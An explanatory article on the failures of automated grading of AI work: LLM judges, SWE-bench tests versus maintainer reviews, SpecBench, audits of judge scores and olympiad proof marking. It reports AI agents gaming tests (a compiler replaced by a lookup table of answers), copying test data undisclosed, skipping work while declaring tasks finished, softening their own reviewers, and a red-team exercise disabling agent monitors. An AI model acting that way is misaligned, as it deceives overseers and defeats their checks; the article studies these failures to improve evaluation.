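Haiku solved the interval task in all three attempts, while Opus solved it once. Haiku was also the better judge of that task. When it judged with the same G-Eval template, only 4 of 96 programs scored well but failed the held-out tests, and the search ended with fully correct code. This was a single run, but 4 is far below 90 and 93. Neither model solved the duration task in three attempts, the task on which commit-first judging backfired.

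Gozel argues that the probe predicts where the remedy is safe. The interval task fits this claim less well than it first appears. A judge that solves a task one time in three should usually commit to a wrong solution, yet commit-first judging worked in both runs. At that rate, two correct solutions in a row would happen about one time in nine. Opus may be better at the task than the probe suggested, since three attempts are too few to estimate the rate well, or the two successful runs may have been lucky.

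The probe also requires reliable tests. A developer who has them for every task can score the programs directly, without the judge. The probe is more useful when tests exist for only some of the tasks. Even then, Haiku's success where Opus struggled suggests that neither a judge's general ability nor its record on other tasks reliably predicts how well it will judge a new one.

These results cover only four short functions. One model wrote all the programs, and the judges came from the same company as that model. Gozel set a rule in advance for which tasks to include, found that it excluded all four functions, and reported them anyway. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but has published the tests and run records so that others can recompute the held-out results.

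### Lenient scores for tidy code

Judges also give high marks to code that is tidy but dangerous. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of using one model to rewrite prompts and another to score the results, in contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. One program repeatedly reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it, so it would eventually crash. The judge praised its conventional style and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program had live credentials written into its code and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and described its error handling as defensive.

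Wahi sorts eleven observed failures into four classes, and only one of them concerns the judge's opinions.

| Where the failure arose | An example |
|---|---|
| The judge | It marked down a correct review for ignoring a stray semicolon, although the review had found an illegal three-year contract term |
| The scoring software | It replaced unreadable ratings with a default of 3, so a judge prompt without a rubric beat the original |
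| The reference labels | An import error marked faulty contracts as compliant, and the optimizer deleted correct tax rules to agree |
| Exploitation of the measurement | Agents found stored answers and scored 100% on a set where they scored 68.1% without them |

The stored answers were discovered by accident, because one test case wrongly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No agent doing the analysis honestly would report that, so a perfect score showed that the agents had seen the answers. Wahi now includes such impossible cases on purpose.

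Wahi tried over several rounds to make the code judge less lenient by rewriting its instructions, including stricter definitions of each score and caps on the scores of programs with memory leaks. Agreement with the reference scores did not improve. The judge matched them exactly on 25 of 54 codebases at the start and on 23 after the last of these changes. Wahi then had the judge write its reasons before its score, without changing the rubric. Exact matches rose to 28, and the average error fell from 0.72 points to 0.57.

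This is weak evidence, because the increase was only from 25 to 28 and Wahi ran each version once. Also, only 15 of the 54 codebases had reference scores from experts. Wahi's team tuned a model on those scores and used it to score the other 39.

Mahmud tested the same change more carefully on three models that reviewed hardware code. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the models to trace the code step by step did not help if they still gave the verdict first. A language model writes its response in order, so reasoning that comes after the verdict can't change it. In one case, a model labelled code correct and then explained that it was buggy. Asking the same model several times and taking a majority vote did not help either, because the model nearly always repeated its verdict.

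Most of Mahmud's improvement came from fewer false rejects, which were by far the more common error among those reviewers, so it doesn't show that writing reasons first fixes leniency. Zhou's results suggest that writing reasons first would not be enough once a search or training has adapted to the judge, because most false accepts remained when the judge reasoned with the answer already in view.

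To solve this, Wahi lets the judge advise but not decide. Fixed rules can reject a proposed change even if the judge approves it. The system runs any change that passes both, then undoes it if results get worse. Over about fifty rounds, these safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six had passed both the fixed rules and a model acting as reviewer, but lowered the pass rate when the system ran them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

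## Code patches that pass the tests but would not be merged

Running a change, as Wahi's system did, reveals only the faults the tests can detect. Software projects usually add a human check. A programmer proposes a change by submitting a pull request, which contains the edits, called a patch, and an explanation of them. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for its code, then merge the patch into the project or ask for changes.

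### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks taken from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a user's report of a problem that the project later fixed. An AI agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two groups of tests that the grader then runs:

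- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place. They check that the patch solves the problem.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix. They check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

A patch must pass every test in both groups. The fail-to-pass tests come from the pull request that fixed the issue, so whoever wrote them had one particular solution in mind. In one task, a user of the scikit-learn library asked why a function ignored its `copy` setting. To pass, a patch had to produce a warning with the exact wording contributors had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

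OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to remove tasks like this. They screened 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each, and threw out 68.3% for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks, and AI companies came to report their models' scores on it as a standard measure of programming ability.

### Four maintainers review the patches

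In March 2026, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, reported how many of these patches a maintainer would merge. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, and the 31 that had failed helped show whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They were not told where any patch came from.

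The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Some of these rejections were a matter of taste, since the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average. To adjust for the rejections, METR divided the models' maintainer scores by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge for 34% of the issues gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because every human patch passed the tests.

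The maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores after this adjustment (standard error 2.7), and 34.9 points below without it. These gaps imply that the models solved about 58% of the issues according to the tests, but about 23% according to the maintainers, or 33% after adjustment. The maintainers thus rejected about 60% of the patches that had passed the tests, or about 42% after adjustment. METR summarizes this as roughly half.

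The adjustment rests on 47 patches, and the published error bars leave out the uncertainty from that small sample. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between roughly 15 and 29 points. There is still clearly a gap, and it appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the large figure for pytest may partly reflect one strict reviewer.

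### Which rejections are failures in use

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the issue, had bugs, or broke other code, so the tests had accepted faulty work. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A maintainer has good reason to refuse such code, since somebody will have to understand and change it later, but a user would notice nothing wrong. So the finding that half the patches would not be merged does not mean that half were broken.

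The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Acceptance hardly rose with Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models.

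METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a review. METR thinks better prompting and feedback could resolve many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that usually run on a pull request, although they knew the patches had passed tests. They may have recognized some of the human patches. Ignoring missing tests helped the agents, because the maintainers would normally expect a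 contributor to supply them.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is several generations old, so the study provides little evidence about whether the gap has since grown or shrunk. Maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, maintainer scores rose faster than test scores.

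### What maintainers miss

A maintainer's approval is a judgment-based check, and it also produces false accepts. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined pull requests in which agents had tried to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered a speed-up by the study's criterion, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fixes also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was no evidence of a speed-up.

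Merged patches from agents also need repair somewhat more often than human ones. *Who Finishes the Job* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged agent patches and found that their odds of needing a confirmed follow-up fix were 1.62 times those of human patches in the same projects. If 10% of human patches needed a fix, about 15% of agent patches would. The agent that wrote the patch also supplied the fix in 69.6% of cases. At merge time, the patches that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the rest, which suggests that a more careful reading would not have caught many of them.

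Averages for AI-written code can hide large differences between products. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covered 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents and from human developers, and followed the merged changes for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the human developers.

### Programs that work one feature at a time

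SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent, but programmers usually let their agents run the tests and try again until everything passes. When an agent writes a whole program, there may be more code than anyone can review, so the tests become the main check. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 30 programs for agents to build, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000.

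For each program, the agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. The researchers then ran held-out tests that combined the same features. A database, for example, has to support joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. The visible tests covered these one at a time, while a held-out test might use a query like this one:

```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
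FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.department_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 5;
```

Agents building databases often wrote separate code for each feature, which caused failures when a query combined features. One such query joins two tables and lists the departments with more than five employees. The grouping code worked on a single table, but it couldn't find `departments.name` because that column came from the join. One database of this kind passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

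The agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever the size of the program, but the gap between visible and held-out results grew with size. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Length predicted the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), because some short programs have features that are hard to combine and some long ones split easily into independent parts.

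The most extreme failures were deliberate. When OpenAI's Codex agent was asked to write a compiler for the C programming language, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own program only looked up those results, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure discarded that compiler because the lookup table had a higher visible score.

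Exploits like this were rare. Most gaps came from features that didn't work together or from unusual inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but much of it looks more like work the agent left unfinished because the visible tests didn't require it.

Letting the agent see tests that combine features cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, so the agent could evidently do the work once the tests required it. But the gap on the C compiler task grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. The database result is also less precise than it looks, because that task had only 11 held-out tests.

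A large test suite can still omit a whole category of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs, which checked only that valid programs ran correctly. On the SpecBench compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all its failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments.

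In an earlier study by the same researchers, included as an appendix, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. In 73.8% of cases, the program ran faster by itself but did not speed up the training of a full model. The gap between the two success rates grew with more optimization, from 26.4 percentage points after ten rounds to 57.8 after a hundred.

### Tests that reject working patches

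Tests can also be too strict, even in SWE-bench Verified, which was screened. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. One issue asked for a diagram tool to show the types that programmers had declared in their code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails at the import. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for things that the description had left out. One human pull request had fixed three problems in a mathematical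 function. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

The engineers audited tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which is still higher than the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

METR's maintainer study assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. A small check supported this, finding valid patches that failed on only 1 of 27 issues, but those issues were not a random sample. If unfair tests are as common as the audit suggests, the true gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate is somewhat smaller than 24.2 points.

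Overly strict tests can reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added this parameter. The tests were hidden, but the human solution had been public for years. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some human fixes from memory.

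OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict and others too weak. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault human reviewers chose most often was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch could pass.

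Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, found that SWE-Bench Pro rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE, according to VentureBeat. An LLM judge decided which patches were correct, so these rates include the judge's own mistakes, and Datacurve has an interest in the comparison. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the solution from the project's history.

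### Grading what a maintainer would merge

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to build a benchmark that avoids both kinds of error and also measures quality. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects created its 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). For each task, the maintainer listed the requirements a patch would have to meet to be merged. A patch that misses any requirement classed as a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the requirements that it meets.

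Several of the grading methods address faults found in other benchmarks:

| Problem | What FrontierCode does |
|---|---|
| A test requires a function name that the task never mentioned | A language model adapts the test to the names in the patch before the grader runs it |
| The agent's own tests would pass on the unfixed code | The grader runs them on that code, where they must fail |
| The patch changes unrelated code | The grader limits which files and how many lines it may change |
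| The code works but is hard to maintain | An LLM judge reads it against written criteria |
| A wrong solution might pass | The task's creator writes deliberately bad solutions and tries to get them accepted |

Lu and colleagues report that these methods reduce errors by 81% compared with SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe the reduction in one place as a lower false-positive rate and in another as fewer misclassifications of every kind. Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from learning them, which also makes the figure hard for outsiders to check.

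As in the maintainer study, a working patch can still be unfit to merge. One task was to send every warning in a program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if somebody later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

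In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. A harder version followed in October. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for lesser faults, so these scores are not the shares of patches that a maintainer would merge. The share that clears every blocker must be at least as high as the score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the previous version also gave zero to any run flagged for looking up the solution online.

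The October version puts more weight on thoroughness. If a user reports a bug and the same bug exists in a closely related part of the program, the patch should fix both, even though the user mentioned only one. A patch that fixes only the reported bug fails in use, and tests written only for that bug would not catch the failure.

Reviewers at Cognition also often found subtle cases that the projects' merged human solutions handled wrongly. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution now differs from the merged one. In one project, an auditing agent found a security vulnerability in code that the maintainers had accepted. Cognition's staff confirmed the vulnerability and reported it to the maintainers.

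## Long agent tasks reported as finished when they are not

An agent's work on a job lasting hours may include thousands of lines of code and dozens of experiments. The person who assigned the job therefore often reads only the closing summary, which the agent can improve without improving the work.

Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for the AI safety group Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes this problem in work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large or hard-to-check tasks, the models often skipped parts, played down problems and declared the job finished.

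In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a download. The plan also called for tests and for a way to interrupt the program at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program went on using the old ones. With invented functions, the result looked something like this:

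```python
def load_pages(urls):
    return [fetch(url) for url in urls]

async def load_pages_async(urls):
    return await asyncio.gather(*(fetch_async(url) for url in urls))

pages = load_pages(urls)
```

The last line still calls the old function. The existing tests passed because they tested code that the agent had not changed. The agent had not added the interruptions or tested anything, and in its summary it described an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, the agent acknowledged that it had not. Greenblatt then told it to remove the old versions, and the agent again left part of the work undone without saying so.

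Another agent ran a script to set up new computers. The script printed errors, but the agent told Greenblatt only that the job was done. A third agent built a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but they gave away the result of one step. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the agent displayed a neat sample without comment, though it pointed out the flaw at once when asked whether there were any issues.

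### Reviewers that believed the write-up

Greenblatt found that having a second model review the work gave a reasonable picture in straightforward cases, provided the reviewer was told to be critical and to distrust existing descriptions of the work. On harder tasks, reviewers sometimes accepted a persuasive write-up even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the review much milder.

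Cheating also distorted comparisons between agents, because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. Greenblatt once had several agents work in parallel on raising a numerical score, then asked a model to merge their approaches. One approach had scored high by blatantly cheating. The merging model did not flag this, and Greenblatt wasted time having it tune the combination. When asked, the model immediately confirmed the cheating.

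To stop agents from quitting early, Greenblatt gave them a checklist to complete before finishing. Agents skipped steps, called missing work a "documented limitation" or cited time constraints that did not exist. Greenblatt then added software that let an agent stop only after it wrote a sentence promising it had completed the whole checklist. Agents sometimes wrote the sentence when it was untrue. The software had the same weakness as the summary because it checked only what the agent wrote.

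It worked better to split the job into smaller tasks, have a separate agent compare the results with the instructions, and start a fresh agent on whatever was missing. Greenblatt estimates that measures tailored to particular problems resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another, but they also made the work slower and more bloated. Reviewers seemed somewhat worse at judging a project when the agents had already been using reviews to decide what to do next. Similarly, programs in Gozel's search adapted to the judge selecting them.

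### Greenblatt's explanation and forecasts

Greenblatt calls the general tendency apparent-success-seeking, meaning that a model tries to look as if it has performed well, which may make its actual performance worse. The proposed cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. Suppose a task has ten parts and the grader can properly check only seven. If the model attempts the other three and does them visibly badly, it may lose points. If it leaves them out without saying so, the grader may not notice, and training would then reinforce leaving them out.

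This fits Greenblatt's observation that agents tended to skip difficult parts that a program could not easily test. But it is an inference from the models' behaviour, and the essay has no data on how Anthropic graded them in training. Greenblatt suspects a jumble of habits that happened to score well, and does not think the models are deliberately sabotaging anything.

Some of the early stopping may come from limits on context, the amount of text that a model can work with at once. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context. A model could learn this habit if running out of context during training meant failing the task. Opus 4.6 has five times as much context and left far fewer tasks badly incomplete, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to the extra context. But Greenblatt saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6, in well over half of the runs on some kinds of task, though the tasks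 had also become harder by then.

Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for the models of April 2027 as Greenblatt's were for Opus 4.6. Greenblatt thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on work that experts disagree about and that no program can check.

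Greenblatt also warns that this use of the models is unusual. The tasks were often close to the limit of what the models could do, and teams of agents often worked on them for long periods without a person involved. Greenblatt expects much less of this behaviour when a programmer works closely with a model on ordinary software. The essay is good evidence that the problem exists, but not of how often a typical user will meet it.

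### Lack of ability or the wrong aim

Readers who commented on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* mostly accepted its observations, and some had seen them in ordinary programming. One wrote that Opus 4.6 broke something several times a week and then dismissed the failing test as an old problem, almost never checking whether it had failed before. Another, who runs a software security company, described models that reported harmless features as problems when they could not find a real vulnerability.

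The commenters disagreed more about the explanation. Wei Dai distinguished between an AI that doesn't try hard and one that tries but isn't good enough, and suggested that the second could be the more serious danger when AI systems do safety research. This is because people can notice poor effort even on fairly easy tasks, but a sincere mistake on a hard problem may look right to everyone, including the model that made it. Another commenter thought Greenblatt had understated the role of motive, because a model doing its best to earn the rewards it received in training would behave just this way. In a separate exchange, Greenblatt placed current models "somewhere in between" incompetence and a wrong aim.

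When asked, the agents quickly admitted that a conversion was unfinished, so they could recognize the gap, which is evidence against a pure lack of ability. But a direct question also leads the model to check its work, so an admission doesn't prove that it had noticed the gap when it wrote its summary. Lack of ability is a weaker explanation in the case of the failed set-up script, because the agent had just received the error messages.

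An employee of an AI company, who sometimes describes current models as "pretty aligned", wrote that the essay had raised their estimate of how common these behaviours are. The employee still considered the behaviours less alarming than deliberate deception, partly because current models generally admit their mistakes when asked, but acknowledged that early versions of a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had in rare cases taken steps to conceal mistakes. Asking an agent what it left out takes little effort and often works, but it depends on the agent answering honestly.

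Anthropic released Opus 4.7 a few days after the essay appeared, and one commenter found the model better at finishing entire tasks. This is only one user's impression, but it is consistent with the direction Greenblatt forecast.

### Measuring the gap between claims and results

One developer tried to measure apparent-success-seeking with an everyday request. The developer gave four models a spam filter's prompt and the messages used to test it, then asked them to add new examples to the prompt that would make the filter more accurate. Each model did this 20 times. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied a test message into the prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 11 runs and Qwen3-coder in 15. Gemini disclosed the copying in two of those 11 runs, and Qwen never disclosed it.

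Copying inflates the filter's score on the visible messages, so the developer proposed also scoring it on held-out messages. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the success was only apparent. The test was small, did not use the newest models, and counted the copying without measuring that difference.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes evidence from much longer tasks. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined apparently successful runs on tasks that take people many hours and found that the agent had cheated in some of them, for example by hacking the evaluation. METR counts these cases as a share of apparent successes rather than of all runs, which is more useful for someone deciding whether to trust finished work.

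METR also collected incidents from companies and public documents. It concluded that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. It knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. These findings support Greenblatt's description of models trying to look successful at the task at hand.

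*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether agents could do a whole research project. The agents had to invent a technique for training AI models. The target was a technique that humans had recently invented and the agents had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents could spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments.

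GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's improvement, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. Epoch AI could show this because it had a measured human result for comparison. New research usually has no such result, so a reader would have to repeat the experiments or rely on the write-up.

### An audit of 4,096 scores

Graders can also credit agents with work they never did. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 42 models on up to 233 tasks each, including web searches, data analysis and command-line work. An LLM judge contributed to the scores of 4,096 of the 9,218 runs. It received the task, the files the agent had produced, a scoring guide and a summary of the agent's actions.

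The researchers then looked for positive scores that the evidence did not support. Fixed rules flagged suspicious runs, such as those where the agent had written almost nothing, used no tools or saved no file. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, examined each flagged run with the full log of the agent's actions, and the researchers reset to zero any score it found unsupported. The rules flagged 182 scores, and the second judge rejected 143 of them.

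| Pattern | What happened | Scores reset |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock loop | The agent repeated the same steps until it ran out of context, but still got credit | 86 |
| Rubric leakage | The judge took the answer in its scoring guide for the agent's answer | 26 |
| Pseudo-tool-call credulity | The agent wrote text that looked like a command, but nothing ran | 20 |
| Output instability | The output was incomplete or malformed | 7 |
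| Timeout with credit | The agent ran out of time, but still got credit | 4 |

In one task, a model was given a picture of a book and had to write the disease its author died from to a file called `answer.txt`. The model named the right disease in text that looked like a command to write the file, but no command ran and no file existed. The judge still gave it full marks.

Another task asked which places in a table had implausible figures for area or population. The agent answered that none did. The judge's scoring guide listed two, and the judge praised the agent for finding both. The judge had confused the agent's answer with the reference. The agent had not misled anyone, because its answer was plainly wrong.

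The 143 reset scores are only 3.5% of those that involved the judge, but 124 of them came from the twelve models that ran locally on a single graphics card with a small context limit. That is about 10% of those models' judged runs, estimated from the numbers of models and tasks, compared with 0.7% for the 30 commercial models. All the deadlock loops and imitation commands came from local models. Relying on the first judge would have inflated the weaker systems' scores most.

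Liu and colleagues also had human experts score 100 runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first judge's scores differed from the experts' by 0.098 on average, and the audited scores by 0.049. Correcting as few as five runs could produce an improvement of that size, so the sample gives only a rough idea of the benefit. The audit checked only for undeserved credit, so it could not restore points the judge had wrongly withheld. It could also miss polished but faulty work that triggered none of the rules.

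### Checking the artifact and the log

These cases support grading the artifact and the log instead of the agent's report. The artifact is whatever the task was meant to produce, such as a program, a file or a working computer. The log records the commands that ran and what they returned.

| What the agent reports | What to check |
|---|---|
| The program now uses the new code | Whether anything still calls the old functions |
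| All the tests pass | Whether tests of the new behaviour fail on the old code |
| The computers are ready | The script's error messages, and whether the computers work |
| The answer is in the file | Whether the file exists and what it contains |
| The new method gives better results | The result of running it again on data that the agent has not seen |

A program can do several of these checks with little compute, which leaves human or model reviewers more time for the parts that need judgment. A reviewer should see the original instructions and the work before any write-up, because the write-up misled Greenblatt's reviewers. Separating what the computer recorded from what the agent wrote about it also helps, since a log usually contains both. OmniStepBench's first judge had a summary of the agent's actions and still gave credit for a command that never ran.

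The log is reliable only if the agent can't alter it or switch it off. According to METR, one of its researchers played the part of an AI model inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher needed notes and brainstorming to plan this, and monitors with access to those would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR expects that current models would find it very hard to defeat monitors that also cover their reasoning.

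Logs are less helpful when the output is an argument or a plan, because they can show that an agent read the sources and ran the calculations but not that its conclusion is right. A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggested waiting in such cases, since a strategy memo that nobody can evaluate today may be much easier to judge in six months, once its predictions have come true or failed. The commenter conceded that waiting would not help much with questions such as whether an AI safety research agenda is any good, because experts may still disagree years later.

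## Written proofs graded by experts and by models

Mathematicians who read the same proof usually come to agree on whether it is correct, unlike experts judging a research agenda. So proofs are a good test of how well people and models judge a written argument.

Many mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, because a program can compare it with an answer key. But a right answer doesn't show that the argument behind it is right. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for high school students, asks for every positive whole number *k* that makes

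[C(*n*, 0)ᵏ + C(*n*, 1)ᵏ + … + C(*n*, *n*)ᵏ] / (*n* + 1)

a whole number for every positive whole number *n*. Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. When *n* is 2, these numbers are 1, 2 and 1, so the expression equals (2 + 2ᵏ)/3. This comes to 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 as *k* goes from 1 to 4. A solver could guess from the pattern that the answer is all even numbers, and the guess would be right. But the solver has tried only one value of *n*. The hard part is proving that no other *n* breaks the pattern, and an answer key can't show whether the solver has done that.

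### How olympiad proofs are marked

Olympiad graders read the whole proof and give it 0 to 7 points, using a marking scheme that lists what each step is worth. In another 2025 problem, *k* and *d* are fixed positive whole numbers, and contestants must prove that, for every large enough odd *n*, all the digits of *n*ᵏ in base 2*n* are greater than *d*. For example, if *k* is 2 and *n* is 101, the base is 202 and the digits are 50 and 101, since 101² = 50 × 202 + 101.

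Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, divided the points for this problem as follows:

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Write a formula for each digit | 1 |
| Rearrange the formula so that it is easy to bound | 3 |
| Show how large each digit must be | 2 |
| Choose a large enough starting value for *n*, having proved that *n*ᵏ has at most *k* digits | 1 |

Partial credit gives the grader two decisions to make: whether a step is wrong, and how many points the mistake should cost.

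### Expert and model marks in 2025

Petrov and colleagues ran eleven models four times on each of the six USAMO problems. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, so those models could not have trained on the solutions. Four experts marked the proofs, two for each problem. All four had been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one.

The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 released after the contest, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or less. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. In all four of its attempts at the last problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the experts could not find. On another problem, a model called QwQ worked out that every even number was a solution but gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov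 and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed number.

Three models also marked the proofs. Each received the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of good marking.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Experts | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
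| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

The model o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many points as the experts did. It also gave QwQ the highest total of all eleven models, so a developer who used this grader to choose a model would have picked one that the experts ranked near the bottom.

The third grader, o4-mini, came much closer to the experts' scores. But it scored proofs by models from OpenAI, which also made o4-mini, an average of about 8 points out of 42 too high, compared with about 3 points for other companies' models. Petrov and colleagues call this a bias toward OpenAI's models. They also found the proofs by OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-pro unusually clear, so o4-mini may have been rewarding clear writing rather than favoring related models.

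### How far model proofs have improved

Model proofs soon got much better. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve. But the proofs satisfied the contest's own graders, who found most of them easy to follow, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. The models tested in *MathArena* (2025), including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still scored below 40% on the same contest.

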